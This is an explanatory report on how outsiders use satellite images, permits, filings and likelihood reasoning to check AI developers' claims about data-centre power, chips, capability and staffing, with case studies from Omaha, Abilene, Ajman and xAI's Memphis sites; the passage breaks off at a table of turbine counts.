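# How outsiders can check AI developers' claims from public records and other open sources

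## What can an outsider check, and what makes a public trace believable?

Open-source intelligence is the practice of drawing conclusions from information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, building permits, company filings and job adverts. Arms-control researchers use it to follow weapons programmes, and journalists use it to document wars. More recently, a few people have applied it to AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They look for public traces, which are records or visible signs that an activity leaves outside the company, where others can examine them. Training a large model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and building one requires land, permits, electricity and suppliers.

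Outside checking is useful because most claims about an AI developer come from the developer, which gains investors, customers and recruits if people believe them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 14 interviews with specialists in open-source investigation, computer security and AI safety, advises investigators to treat AI companies as interested parties, even when the companies publish safety evaluations. An interested party may well be telling the truth, but it would often make the same statement if it were false.

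The claims that matter most to outsiders fall into four kinds:

- Computing power: Elon Musk's posts about Colossus 2, a data centre that his company xAI runs in Memphis, are part of the basis for an estimate of 110,000 working Nvidia GB200 chips there, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.
- Model capability: OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by the company's own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern".
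- Dates: OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- Safety staffing: about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, which a live report from the court, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), summarised.

### Four steps, and why vague claims defeat them

To check any of these claims, an investigator states the claim precisely, works out what must exist if it is true, looks for that trace, and compares what they find with the claim.

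The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a good example of checking a company's claim. Khazna, a builder of data centres in the Middle East, was constructing a large one at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In a press release on 21 April 2025, it said the "steel structures" were complete. For that to be true, the whole building needed a steel frame on finished foundations. A satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. The image was taken 18 days before the press release, so on its own it leaves a small chance that the claim was true. Later images make that much less likely, because in late August the metal supports were still nearing completion and the eastern end had none.

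Checks like this can also support a company's claims. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter.

The one weak point in the case against the April claim, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes, is that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The second step of the method depends on knowing what the words refer to. If a phrase fits several states of the building, no image can contradict it. Khazna's opening date also became harder to check. The company first promised a site "operational by Q3 2025", which anyone could test. It missed that date, since the roof was still unfinished that November. By April, it had changed the promise to an "initial project phase" due in December 2026. The new date is more realistic, but outsiders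 cannot tell what must be finished by then.

OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern is even harder to check. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, a figure that supporters and sceptics could both cite as evidence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, when chief executive Sam Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level assistant by the following September. That statement would still have been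 true if OpenAI had missed the date.

An investigator can sometimes make a vague claim testable by writing down a quantity, a unit, a place and a date before looking at any evidence. For example, "a one-gigawatt data centre" might refer to IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, or to facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The two can differ by hundreds of megawatts. If the company will not say which it means, the investigator can test each reading and report both results.

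### How much a piece of evidence should count

The comparison in the fourth step seldom gives a plain yes or no. A likelihood ratio expresses how far a piece of evidence should move an outsider's opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

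In an invented example, a company claims that a data centre will open by December, and an outsider initially gives the claim even odds, 1 to 1. The company then says in a press release that work is on schedule. Suppose companies put out such releases for 80% of sites that open on time and 40% of sites that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

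Next, five news outlets run the story, all copying the one press release. Once the company had issued it, these articles would have appeared whether or not the site was on schedule, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 67%. Someone who treated each article as separate evidence with a ratio of 2 would double the odds five more times, reach 64 to 1, and wrongly feel 98% sure.

An aerial photograph from September is stronger evidence. Suppose it shows cooling equipment along every hall, which would be true by then of 90% of on-time sites and only 15% of late ones. The ratio is 6, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 and the probability to 92%. If the photograph had shown any hall without the equipment, the ratio would have been 0.1 divided by 0.85, or about 0.12, and the probability would have dropped to 19%.

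In real cases nobody knows these percentages, and two careful people may choose different ones. A rough calculation is still useful because the investigator has to consider how often the same evidence would appear if the claim were false.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have a theory of why the press release was worth so little. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. If education takes less effort for able people, they will get more of it, and employers can infer ability from a degree even if the degree taught nothing useful. The signal works because of this difference in effort. A field of industrial chillers works similarly, because buying them would be a waste of money for a company without chips to cool. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, covers the opposite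 case, called cheap talk. The speaker knows something the listener does not, can speak without expense or any penalty for lying, and would like the listener to believe something a little different from the truth. Their standard example can be restated in megawatts (MW). Suppose a site's capacity could be anything from 0 to 1,000 MW, with each value equally likely, and the company always wants outsiders to believe it is 100 MW higher than it is. Because listeners know this and discount what they hear, the most the company can credibly convey is whether the capacity is above or below 300 MW. If it wants to exaggerate by 250 MW or more, its words carry no information at all. The theory therefore predicts that a speaker who gains from exaggerating and faces no penalty for lying will be vague, even when listeners allow for the exaggeration.

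### What makes a trace informative

The first question about a trace is therefore how much it would cost to fake. Cooling equipment would be expensive to fake, and it is also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that maps large data centres, explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that companies can hardly hide the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars of hardware from overheating. But even chillers in plain view can mislead, because a company could install them months before any chips arrive. They are good evidence of what a site is for and weaker evidence that it is running.

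An outside estimate can be less independent of the company than it looks. Epoch AI's estimate of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 drew on Musk's earlier posts as well as on what Epoch AI could see of the battery facility and of the gas turbines, which xAI had installed across the state border in Mississippi. Treating the estimate as confirmation of those posts would count Musk's claims twice, which is the same error as with the five news articles but harder to notice.

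A legal penalty for false statements can make a claim more believable. A witness who lies in court risks prosecution for perjury, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks a lawsuit. The claim of 200 safety staff therefore deserves somewhat more credit in testimony than it would in a blog post.

Even sworn evidence goes out of date. At the trial, Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, listed the company's safety groups, including the preparedness team, which handled its framework for severe risks. OpenAI has since broken up that team, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports. Satellite images can also be out of date, because providers release old pictures more readily than new ones.

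How directly a trace bears on the claim also matters. A satellite can photograph a roof but not the chips beneath it, and the roof is even weaker evidence of what a model can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show which company uses it, since developers rent computing power under deals that are sometimes secret. The traces that are hardest to fake tend to be less direct. They are mostly physical infrastructure, while the evidence closest to a claim about capability or staffing is usually inside the company, which decides whether to release it.

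Two groups of researchers have rated open sources for related purposes. Bollinger and colleagues graded twelve kinds of trace and gave procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings a high mark for feasibility and a medium one for detection value. Their subject is AI systems that escape human control, and they have not tested the ratings against real cases. The high mark for feasibility should carry over to company claims, because the documents are equally easy to get. The medium mark may be too low for claims about what a company has bought, because purchase records bear directly on them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) placed satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements to stronger checks such as monitoring devices on chips, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. But they wanted methods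 that would work against a government determined to cheat, a harder task than catching a company that has exaggerated in a press release.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

Epoch AI does much of the public work. Its *What is Epoch* describes an open-source intelligence programme that tracks AI models, hardware and supercomputers, funded by philanthropy and earned revenue. In November 2025, its data-centre map covered only an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, after a grant of $2.74 million in March for a public data-centre tracker. Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms, and it holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. These ties give it reasons to stay on good terms with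 the companies it measures, but it discloses them and publishes its methods, so a sceptic can rework the estimates.

Newspaper readers can't check how SemiAnalysis, a research firm often cited in the press, reaches its figures on data centres, because its model is private and they see only the conclusions. The firm sells models of chip shipments and data-centre supply to large cloud companies, hedge funds and government agencies. These customers have money at stake, which is some reason to trust the numbers. *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, Abram Brown's profile of the firm's founder in The Information, describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Patel told Brown that Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events after he published details ahead of a conference.

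Journalists at outlets such as 404 Media and The Information, which depend on advertisers or subscribers, do some of this work too. Local campaigners have fewer resources and a narrower interest, but they know the site. In Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a donor-funded legal charity, obtained photographs from a flight over xAI's first data centre in March 2025 that were clear enough for people to count the gas turbines.

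The Federation of American Scientists edited and published the study of Khazna's site, and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, funded it through a fellowship. The study's author had earlier worked on Epoch AI's data-centre map and reused Epoch AI's labelled images for the section on xAI. Because the study and Epoch AI's work overlap in this way, any agreement between them about Memphis is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

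## How do satellite images and permits show how much computing power a site has?

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the cooling equipment outside. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, and in most AI data centres the equipment that removes the heat stands on the roof or beside the walls. Epoch AI uses the size of that equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw, then works out how many chips the power could run and how those chips compare with a standard one, the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes each step. The early steps use features visible in photographs, while the later ones need information about the chips that has to come from other sources.

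### Finding and recognising a site

The search for a data centre usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI reads company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, and it learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. If a tip gives only a county, the researchers look through Google Earth and free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, for large patches of freshly cleared land. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found likely buildings this way and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project nearby in New Albany, Ohio.

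From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- Cooling equipment: rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators: a row of plain rectangular units, usually diesel, along the side of the building.
- A substation: in the United States, usually a grey slab carrying boxes and cables.

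Cooling equipment is the most distinctive sign of an AI data centre, because the chips draw so much power and give it off as heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a big building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. It also warns that substations in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors.

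Image resolution limits what an investigator can see. Each pixel of a free Sentinel-2 image covers a square of ground ten metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Recent images that sharp often cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

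### Dating the construction

A series of satellite images gives fairly good dates for land clearing, roofing and the arrival of cooling equipment. The opening date is harder to determine because switching on the computers changes little outside, so Epoch AI infers it. In *Google Omaha*, it concludes that the first building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, was running by 8 April 2024 from the fact that the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment had looked complete for five.

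Small details in an image can help show whether a building is running. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, an image from September 2025 showed cars parked neatly beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still stood around Building 2. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* cites this to support its view that only Building 1 was fully running. At another site, Epoch AI saw water vapour rising from five of the seven cooling towers on each of two buildings and concluded that both were running close to full capacity.

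A building can look finished from the outside before its computers are running. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI had assumed that they would be running from 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

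### What the documents contain

Permits provide some of the information missing from satellite images, especially plans for buildings that do not exist yet. But officials collect this information for their own purposes, which seldom include measuring computing power.

Diesel generators and gas turbines need air-quality permits because they pollute. The permits list the generators, and the applications sometimes include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often buy enough backup generation to carry the site's peak load, so adding up the generators' capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes far below the peak, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites.

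Investigators using the Omaha permit have to estimate how much electricity the site's generators can supply. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, covers 81 large emergency generators in two buildings. It gives the rate at which each burns fuel, measured as heat, but no electrical rating. Together they could produce about 590 MW of heat. If they turn roughly 40% of it into electricity, as large diesel engines typically do, they could supply about 236 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings have 158 MW of IT power, which implies about 190 MW of facility power, so the generators would cover the load with some to spare.

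The fact sheet lists Westwood Solutions LLC as the permit holder and does not mention Google, so an investigator needs another source, such as Data Center Dynamics, to connect the two. It also does not give the IT power, the type of chip or the user.

A permit also limits what a company may build. In 2023, Nebraska allowed 176 of these generators at Omaha, and 81 were in place by the 2025 draft. The state has since proposed allowing 76 more of them and 24 more cooling towers, in a July 2026 notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment titled *Westwood Solutions LLC*. Epoch AI expects a fourth and a fifth building there because Google has cleared enough land. The notice is better evidence than the cleared land that Google wants to expand, but it does not commit the company to building anything.

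Building records give floor area, cost and dates. Texas registers large projects to check that disabled people will be able to use them. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 3 at Abilene as a steel-framed data centre of 484,960 square feet, costing $292 million, with work due to run from 21 March 2025 to 21 March 2026. The owner is Crusoe, the developer, and the tenant is listed as "Not Assigned". A separate record for Building 4, which is the same size, covers fitting out the offices and data halls for $384 million. Its start and finish dates are the same as Building 3's, which suggests they are planning dates only loosely tied to the work.

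The shell and fit-out for a building of this size together cost about $680 million. Epoch AI estimates the full cost at $3.9 billion. Most of the difference is the chips and the equipment around them, which the building records don't include.

The completion date in such a record also needs interpretation. For a campus the developer Vantage is building in Texas, Epoch AI adds six months to the state's completion date to allow for installation and testing.

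Tax-abatement agreements, in which a local government gives up some property tax in return for investment, vary greatly in usefulness. One of the more useful covers Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, Texas. According to The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026), it provides for a first phase of four buildings using up to 530 MW, each with four data halls of 25 MW. The 16 halls total 400 MW. Since 530 MW is about 1.3 times that, and 1.3 is Epoch AI's typical ratio of facility power to IT power, 530 MW is probably the facility power and 400 MW the IT power, although the agreement doesn't label them that way.

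Haskell County, also in Texas, signed a much less informative agreement with a company named Haskell DC Owner in June 2026. Crusoe's name appears in the title of the tax zone. To get the tax relief, the company must invest at least $1 billion, and it expects to finish the first of up to seven phases by the end of 2031. At Epoch AI's usual cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, chips included, $1 billion would pay for about 26 MW, a quarter of the power of one Abilene building. The company can also build none of the phases without breaching the agreement.

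Later versions of a document can omit details that earlier ones included. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that the first tax filings for Goodnight described a campus of seven buildings and 1,030 MW. The amended filings added gas turbines and batteries to the plan and dropped some project details. An investigator should save a copy of every version.

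Many American local governments put permits in searchable online databases, but some publish nothing, and rules differ even more between countries. Without such documents, Epoch AI has little evidence about a site until construction starts.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. Four formulas then lead from cooling to computing power:

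IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last divisor is the speed of one H100, in 8-bit operations per second. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. These figures are double the real speed for most work, so Epoch AI halves them before using them.

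The other factors allow for equipment that uses power or gives off heat without being an AI chip:

| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling overhead | Heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove | Between 1 and the peak PUE |
| Peak PUE | Cooling, lighting and electrical losses at full load | 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, 1.4 for others |
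| Server overhead | Ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers | 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 systems |
| IT overhead | Computing equipment outside the AI servers | 1.14 |

PUE is normally an average over a period, and Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI uses a higher value because it estimates the ratio at full capacity, and cooling uses the most power on hot days. The values for server and IT overhead come from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, so a real data centre's values may differ.

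If a company discloses how many chips it has, the third formula can be reversed to calculate IT power directly. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans, but it seldom has the chip count.

### Omaha: checking the fans against a permit

Outsiders can test Epoch AI's cooling model at Google's Omaha site because the site's air permit includes the cooling towers. Droplets escaping from the towers carry dissolved solids, which count as air pollution. Each tower has two fans, each 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW based on the fans.

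The permit gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which has to be converted to a rate of heat removal. An industry rule equates 3 gallons per minute with one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. The rule assumes the water leaves the tower about 10°F cooler than it entered.

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but they may not cover the same number of towers. Epoch AI describes 210.5 MW as the model's estimate for one building with seven towers, while the permit attributes the 144,480 gallons to 14 towers in two buildings. If the model did give 210.5 MW for seven towers, its estimate was too high by a factor of two.

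More likely, Epoch AI's description is wrong and its number covers both buildings. Its record for the site lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, or 158 MW for the pair. Dividing 210.5 by 158 gives a cooling overhead of 1.33, whereas dividing it by 79 gives 2.7, which is far too large. Even 1.33 is above the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI usually assumes for Google, so it must have allowed for more overhead here.

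On that reading, the model predicted the designed flow of water from fan size very well. The test does not show how much heat the towers remove on a given day, or how much of that heat comes from AI chips.

### Abilene: six sources, one number

Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, with values ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports, and others were results from its cooling and chip models. Epoch AI judged which sources deserved most weight and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, which is below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW.

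A calculation from the number of chips shows why 147 MW is a reasonable choice. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that each building could run up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a whole rack of 72 chips, so read literally the announcement means 3.6 million chips per building, which would need more than 5,000 MW. Epoch AI has found that industry sources using this phrase usually mean individual chips. Each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so:

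50,000 × 1.2 kW = 60 MW for the chips alone

60 MW × 1.53 × 1.14 = 105 MW of IT power

105 MW × 1.4 = 147 MW of facility power

At about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 50,000 chips have the computing power of roughly 126,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 127,000 H100-equivalents per building.

Company statements agree with this. Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building. On an earnings call in September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to the customer, with a total of 618 MW, or 103 MW each. The legal risk of misleading investors gives Oracle's statement some weight, but Crusoe and Oracle work on the same project and probably use the same design figures. The calculation from chips also starts from Crusoe's number. The six sources are therefore less independent than their number suggests, and the cooling equipment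 is the main check that does not depend on the companies' disclosures.

### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling system's real capacity could be as much as double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI also calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW.

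These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model fitted to a set of cases will usually do worse on new ones. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so a close match may only mean that the two methods share an assumption. A better test would be to publish estimates for sites not used in tuning and compare them with figures that come out later.

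Even taken at face value, an error this large means the method can test only some claims. If a company claims 1,000 MW of IT power, an estimate of 500 MW from the cooling is good reason to doubt the claim, but if the estimate is 800 MW, the company may well be right.

The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, which remove heat by letting some of the water evaporate. As a result, its model estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled, and a fan of a given size removes much less heat that way. The mistake is understandable because Fairwater has 172 fans about 20 feet (6 metres) across, according to Tom's Hardware, and the fans on Omaha's evaporative towers are nearly as wide. Epoch AI's *Microsoft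 Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 megawatts of IT power, which is about a third of the mistaken figure after adding cooling and electrical losses.

Epoch AI caught the error because the result was absurd. A misidentification that made an estimate wrong by 50% would be much harder to notice. Epoch AI later published a projection for the whole site in *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), with a warning that its Fairwater figures were more speculative than its others.

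The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI has to rely on documents and other evidence for these buildings. This limitation could affect estimates for a lot of capacity, because Amazon owns the largest site on Epoch AI's map by IT power, a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

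### What is inside, and who uses it

The type of chip can affect a site's computing power more than the megawatts do. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building holds, it looks at which ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It estimates that the first three buildings at Omaha have 79 MW of IT power each. But it puts the first at 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened about two years later, at 111,000, because newer chips do more computing per watt. If Google had put older chips in the third building, or has since replaced those in the first, the images would look the same and the estimate of computing power could be wrong by a factor of almost three.

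A building may also hold no AI chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the final size of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert familiar with the project had said that five ordinary data centres there were not the ones Meta had refitted with H100s, and that one of the tents Meta uses as data halls was not for AI.

It is even harder to tell who uses the chips, because a site's roofs and chillers look the same whoever rents the computing power. At Abilene, Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The state's building record names only Crusoe, and outsiders know about OpenAI because the companies announced it. An investigator can sometimes recognise an owner by its building style, as with Amazon in Mississippi, but a cloud company may rent the same building to several AI developers or change customers without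 moving any chips. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative".

All these estimates describe capacity. Average power use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance. Outsiders can learn little from a photograph about what the machines are doing.

### A more cautious view of the images

The Federation of American Scientists' study examined what a trained analyst can learn about two sites, mainly from satellite images. For Khazna's data centre at Ajman, the author put free images from May 2024 to November 2025 in order and compared them with the company's announcements. This revealed the doubtful claim about steel structures. For xAI's Colossus, a working data centre in Memphis, she labelled the equipment in the images and compared it with public records.

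The study uses Ajman to derive a sequence of stages that an investigator can follow at other sites: clearing, planning of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, cooling and power equipment, and final testing. It also suggests photographing a site before the roof goes on, because the foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Epoch AI's published method does not use this clue.

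The study expresses more doubt about measuring capacity. It accepts Epoch AI's approach as a useful approximation, but notes that the calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, too wide a range to settle many disputes, against a published capacity of 300 MW. It reports a better result from a substation in an October 2025 image. The substation was about the same size as a nearby one that the local utility had labelled as 150 MW, which suggested a similar capacity. That fits the utility's announcement the previous May that it expected to supply another 150 MW to the site.

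It also concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Epoch AI's experience doesn't really contradict this, because Epoch nearly always had a county or a neighbouring site to start from. Once a data centre is finished, ordinary images show little beyond workers' cars. The author suggests that thermal images, which record heat, could help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them with 3.5-metre pixels, which is probably sharp enough to show which buildings are warm.

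### How much of the world the map covers

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), up from about 15% in November 2025. Over that time, the map grew from 13 large American sites to 96 sites in several countries, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip sales.

Much of the missing capacity is probably in data centres that the method tends to miss. There are many data centres under 100 MW, but they attract less news and are harder to spot. The map still covers mostly American sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. If a developer claims more computing power than its mapped sites could hold, the rest may be in buildings that Epoch AI has not found.

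## Did xAI's Memphis data centres match what the company said?

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, runs two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened Colossus 1 in a former factory in 2024 and Colossus 2 the following year. Musk announced the progress of both on X, his social network, and outsiders disputed several of the announcements at the time.

Readers can now check both xAI's claims and outsiders' estimates against a public filing, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public that spring. A company selling shares for the first time must file an S-1, a registration document that describes the business to investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives chip counts and megawatts for individual clusters at both sites.

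### 100,000 chips in July 2024

On 22 July 2024, Musk posted that training had started in Memphis at about 4:20 that morning, "With 100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric". (RDMA lets computers read one another's memory directly over a network.) Tom's Hardware (2024) took this to mean that 100,000 chips were already training, but Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody outside the company knew how much of the cluster was online.

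The available electricity gives an upper limit. The grid supplied only about 8 MW at the time. Tom's Hardware added 35 MW from trailer-sized generators of 2.5 MW each, which implies 14 of them, and cited an estimate from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that 100,000 chips would need around 155 MW. That is 1.55 kilowatts per chip, so:

grid alone: 8 MW ÷ 1.55 kW ≈ 5,200 chips

grid and generators: 43 MW ÷ 1.55 kW ≈ 27,700 chips

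SemiAnalysis's own estimate was about 32,000 chips, with the rest to follow by the end of the year, according to Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. The two figures are compatible, because xAI could have run a few thousand more chips by limiting the power each one drew. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the cluster, Nvidia has said that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived, which leaves little time to install 100,000 chips.

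Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a later reconstruction of the build-up, puts 25,000 H100s and 35 MW of IT power at the site on 11 August 2024, then 100,000 and 139 MW on 2 September. The August figure agrees well with the calculation above. The September figure is weaker evidence because it seems to rest on Musk's word. He announced that same weekend that the 100,000-chip system was online and had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Both of Epoch AI's entries work out at about 1.39 kilowatts per chip, so the power figures were probably calculated from the chip counts, not from separate evidence about the power supply.

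It is unclear whether xAI could power all 100,000 chips in early September. The local utility raised the grid supply to 50 MW over the summer, which would have left about 105 MW for xAI to generate itself. When the site was later approved for 150 MW from the grid, Tom's Hardware presented the approval as the step that would let all the chips run at once.

The S-1 supports Musk's version. In it, SpaceX told investors that it had brought about 100,000 H100s, drawing about 130 MW, online in 122 days. The S-1 gives no start date, but Epoch AI's first image of work at the site, showing a new road, is from 24 April 2024, 131 days before 2 September, so the account is plausible. If it is right, the July claim, as most people read it, was about six weeks early. But Musk wrote only that training had started on a cluster of that size, which would have been true with a few thousand working chips.

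### How many turbines were running in Memphis?

xAI made up for the missing grid power with gas turbines, and these led to a second dispute. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives the dates. In January 2025, xAI applied for a county air permit for 15 turbines. In April, the centre published the photographs from its March flight, which showed 35. A few days later, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running.

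An ordinary photograph cannot show whether a turbine is running, so the centre commissioned thermal images. These showed at least 33 turbines running, according to a news report, *xAI is facing a lawsuit*. The centre campaigns against xAI and represents its opponents in court, so its statements deserve the same caution as the company's, but it released the images so that anyone could count the turbines. The images capture a single day, so the mayor could have been right about an earlier one, but only if xAI then started 18 more turbines within about two weeks, during a public row about them.

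xAI's own claims also make the mayor's number doubtful. Musk had said that 200,000 chips were running by then, which Epoch AI equates to 278 MW of IT power. The 35 turbines could reportedly generate 421 MW, or about 12 MW each, so 15 of them would have supplied 180 MW. The larger grid connection was only just coming into use: Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported in May that the site's 150 MW substation had gone online. With 50 MW from the grid, 15 turbines would have given the site 230 MW, too little for the computers at full load even before cooling. The hot turbines contradicted the mayor, but they made Musk's claim about the chips more believable.

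Some reports also got the permits wrong. Data Center Dynamics wrote that xAI was permitted to operate 15 turbines, but in April 2025 xAI had only applied for the permit. The county granted it on 2 July. Officials had argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit. After the Southern Environmental Law Center threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines that the permit would not cover.

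By May 2026, 12 turbines remained, with a total capacity of about 198 MW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which combines satellite images with utility and permit records. Cleanview believes the grid was supplying 300 MW by then.

Capacity at Colossus 1 has also fallen at times. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some chillers before their replacements were ready, and lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW until November. Musk's statement in July 2025 that 230,000 chips were operational may therefore have been true when he made it but false two months later. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it gave the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which is close to Musk's count and Epoch AI's estimate.

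### The power plant in Mississippi

Colossus 2 has no grid supply, according to Cleanview. Its electricity comes from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border, where an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought the site of an old power station in July 2025. That month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would need no permit, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year.

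The Southern Environmental Law Center dates the first public sign of working turbines to November 2025, when neighbours complained about the noise. Earlier satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* show several turbines in place but not fully connected on 8 September. By 19 October they look connected, with little construction around them.

The number of turbines at Southaven depends on the date and on who was counting:

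| Date | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
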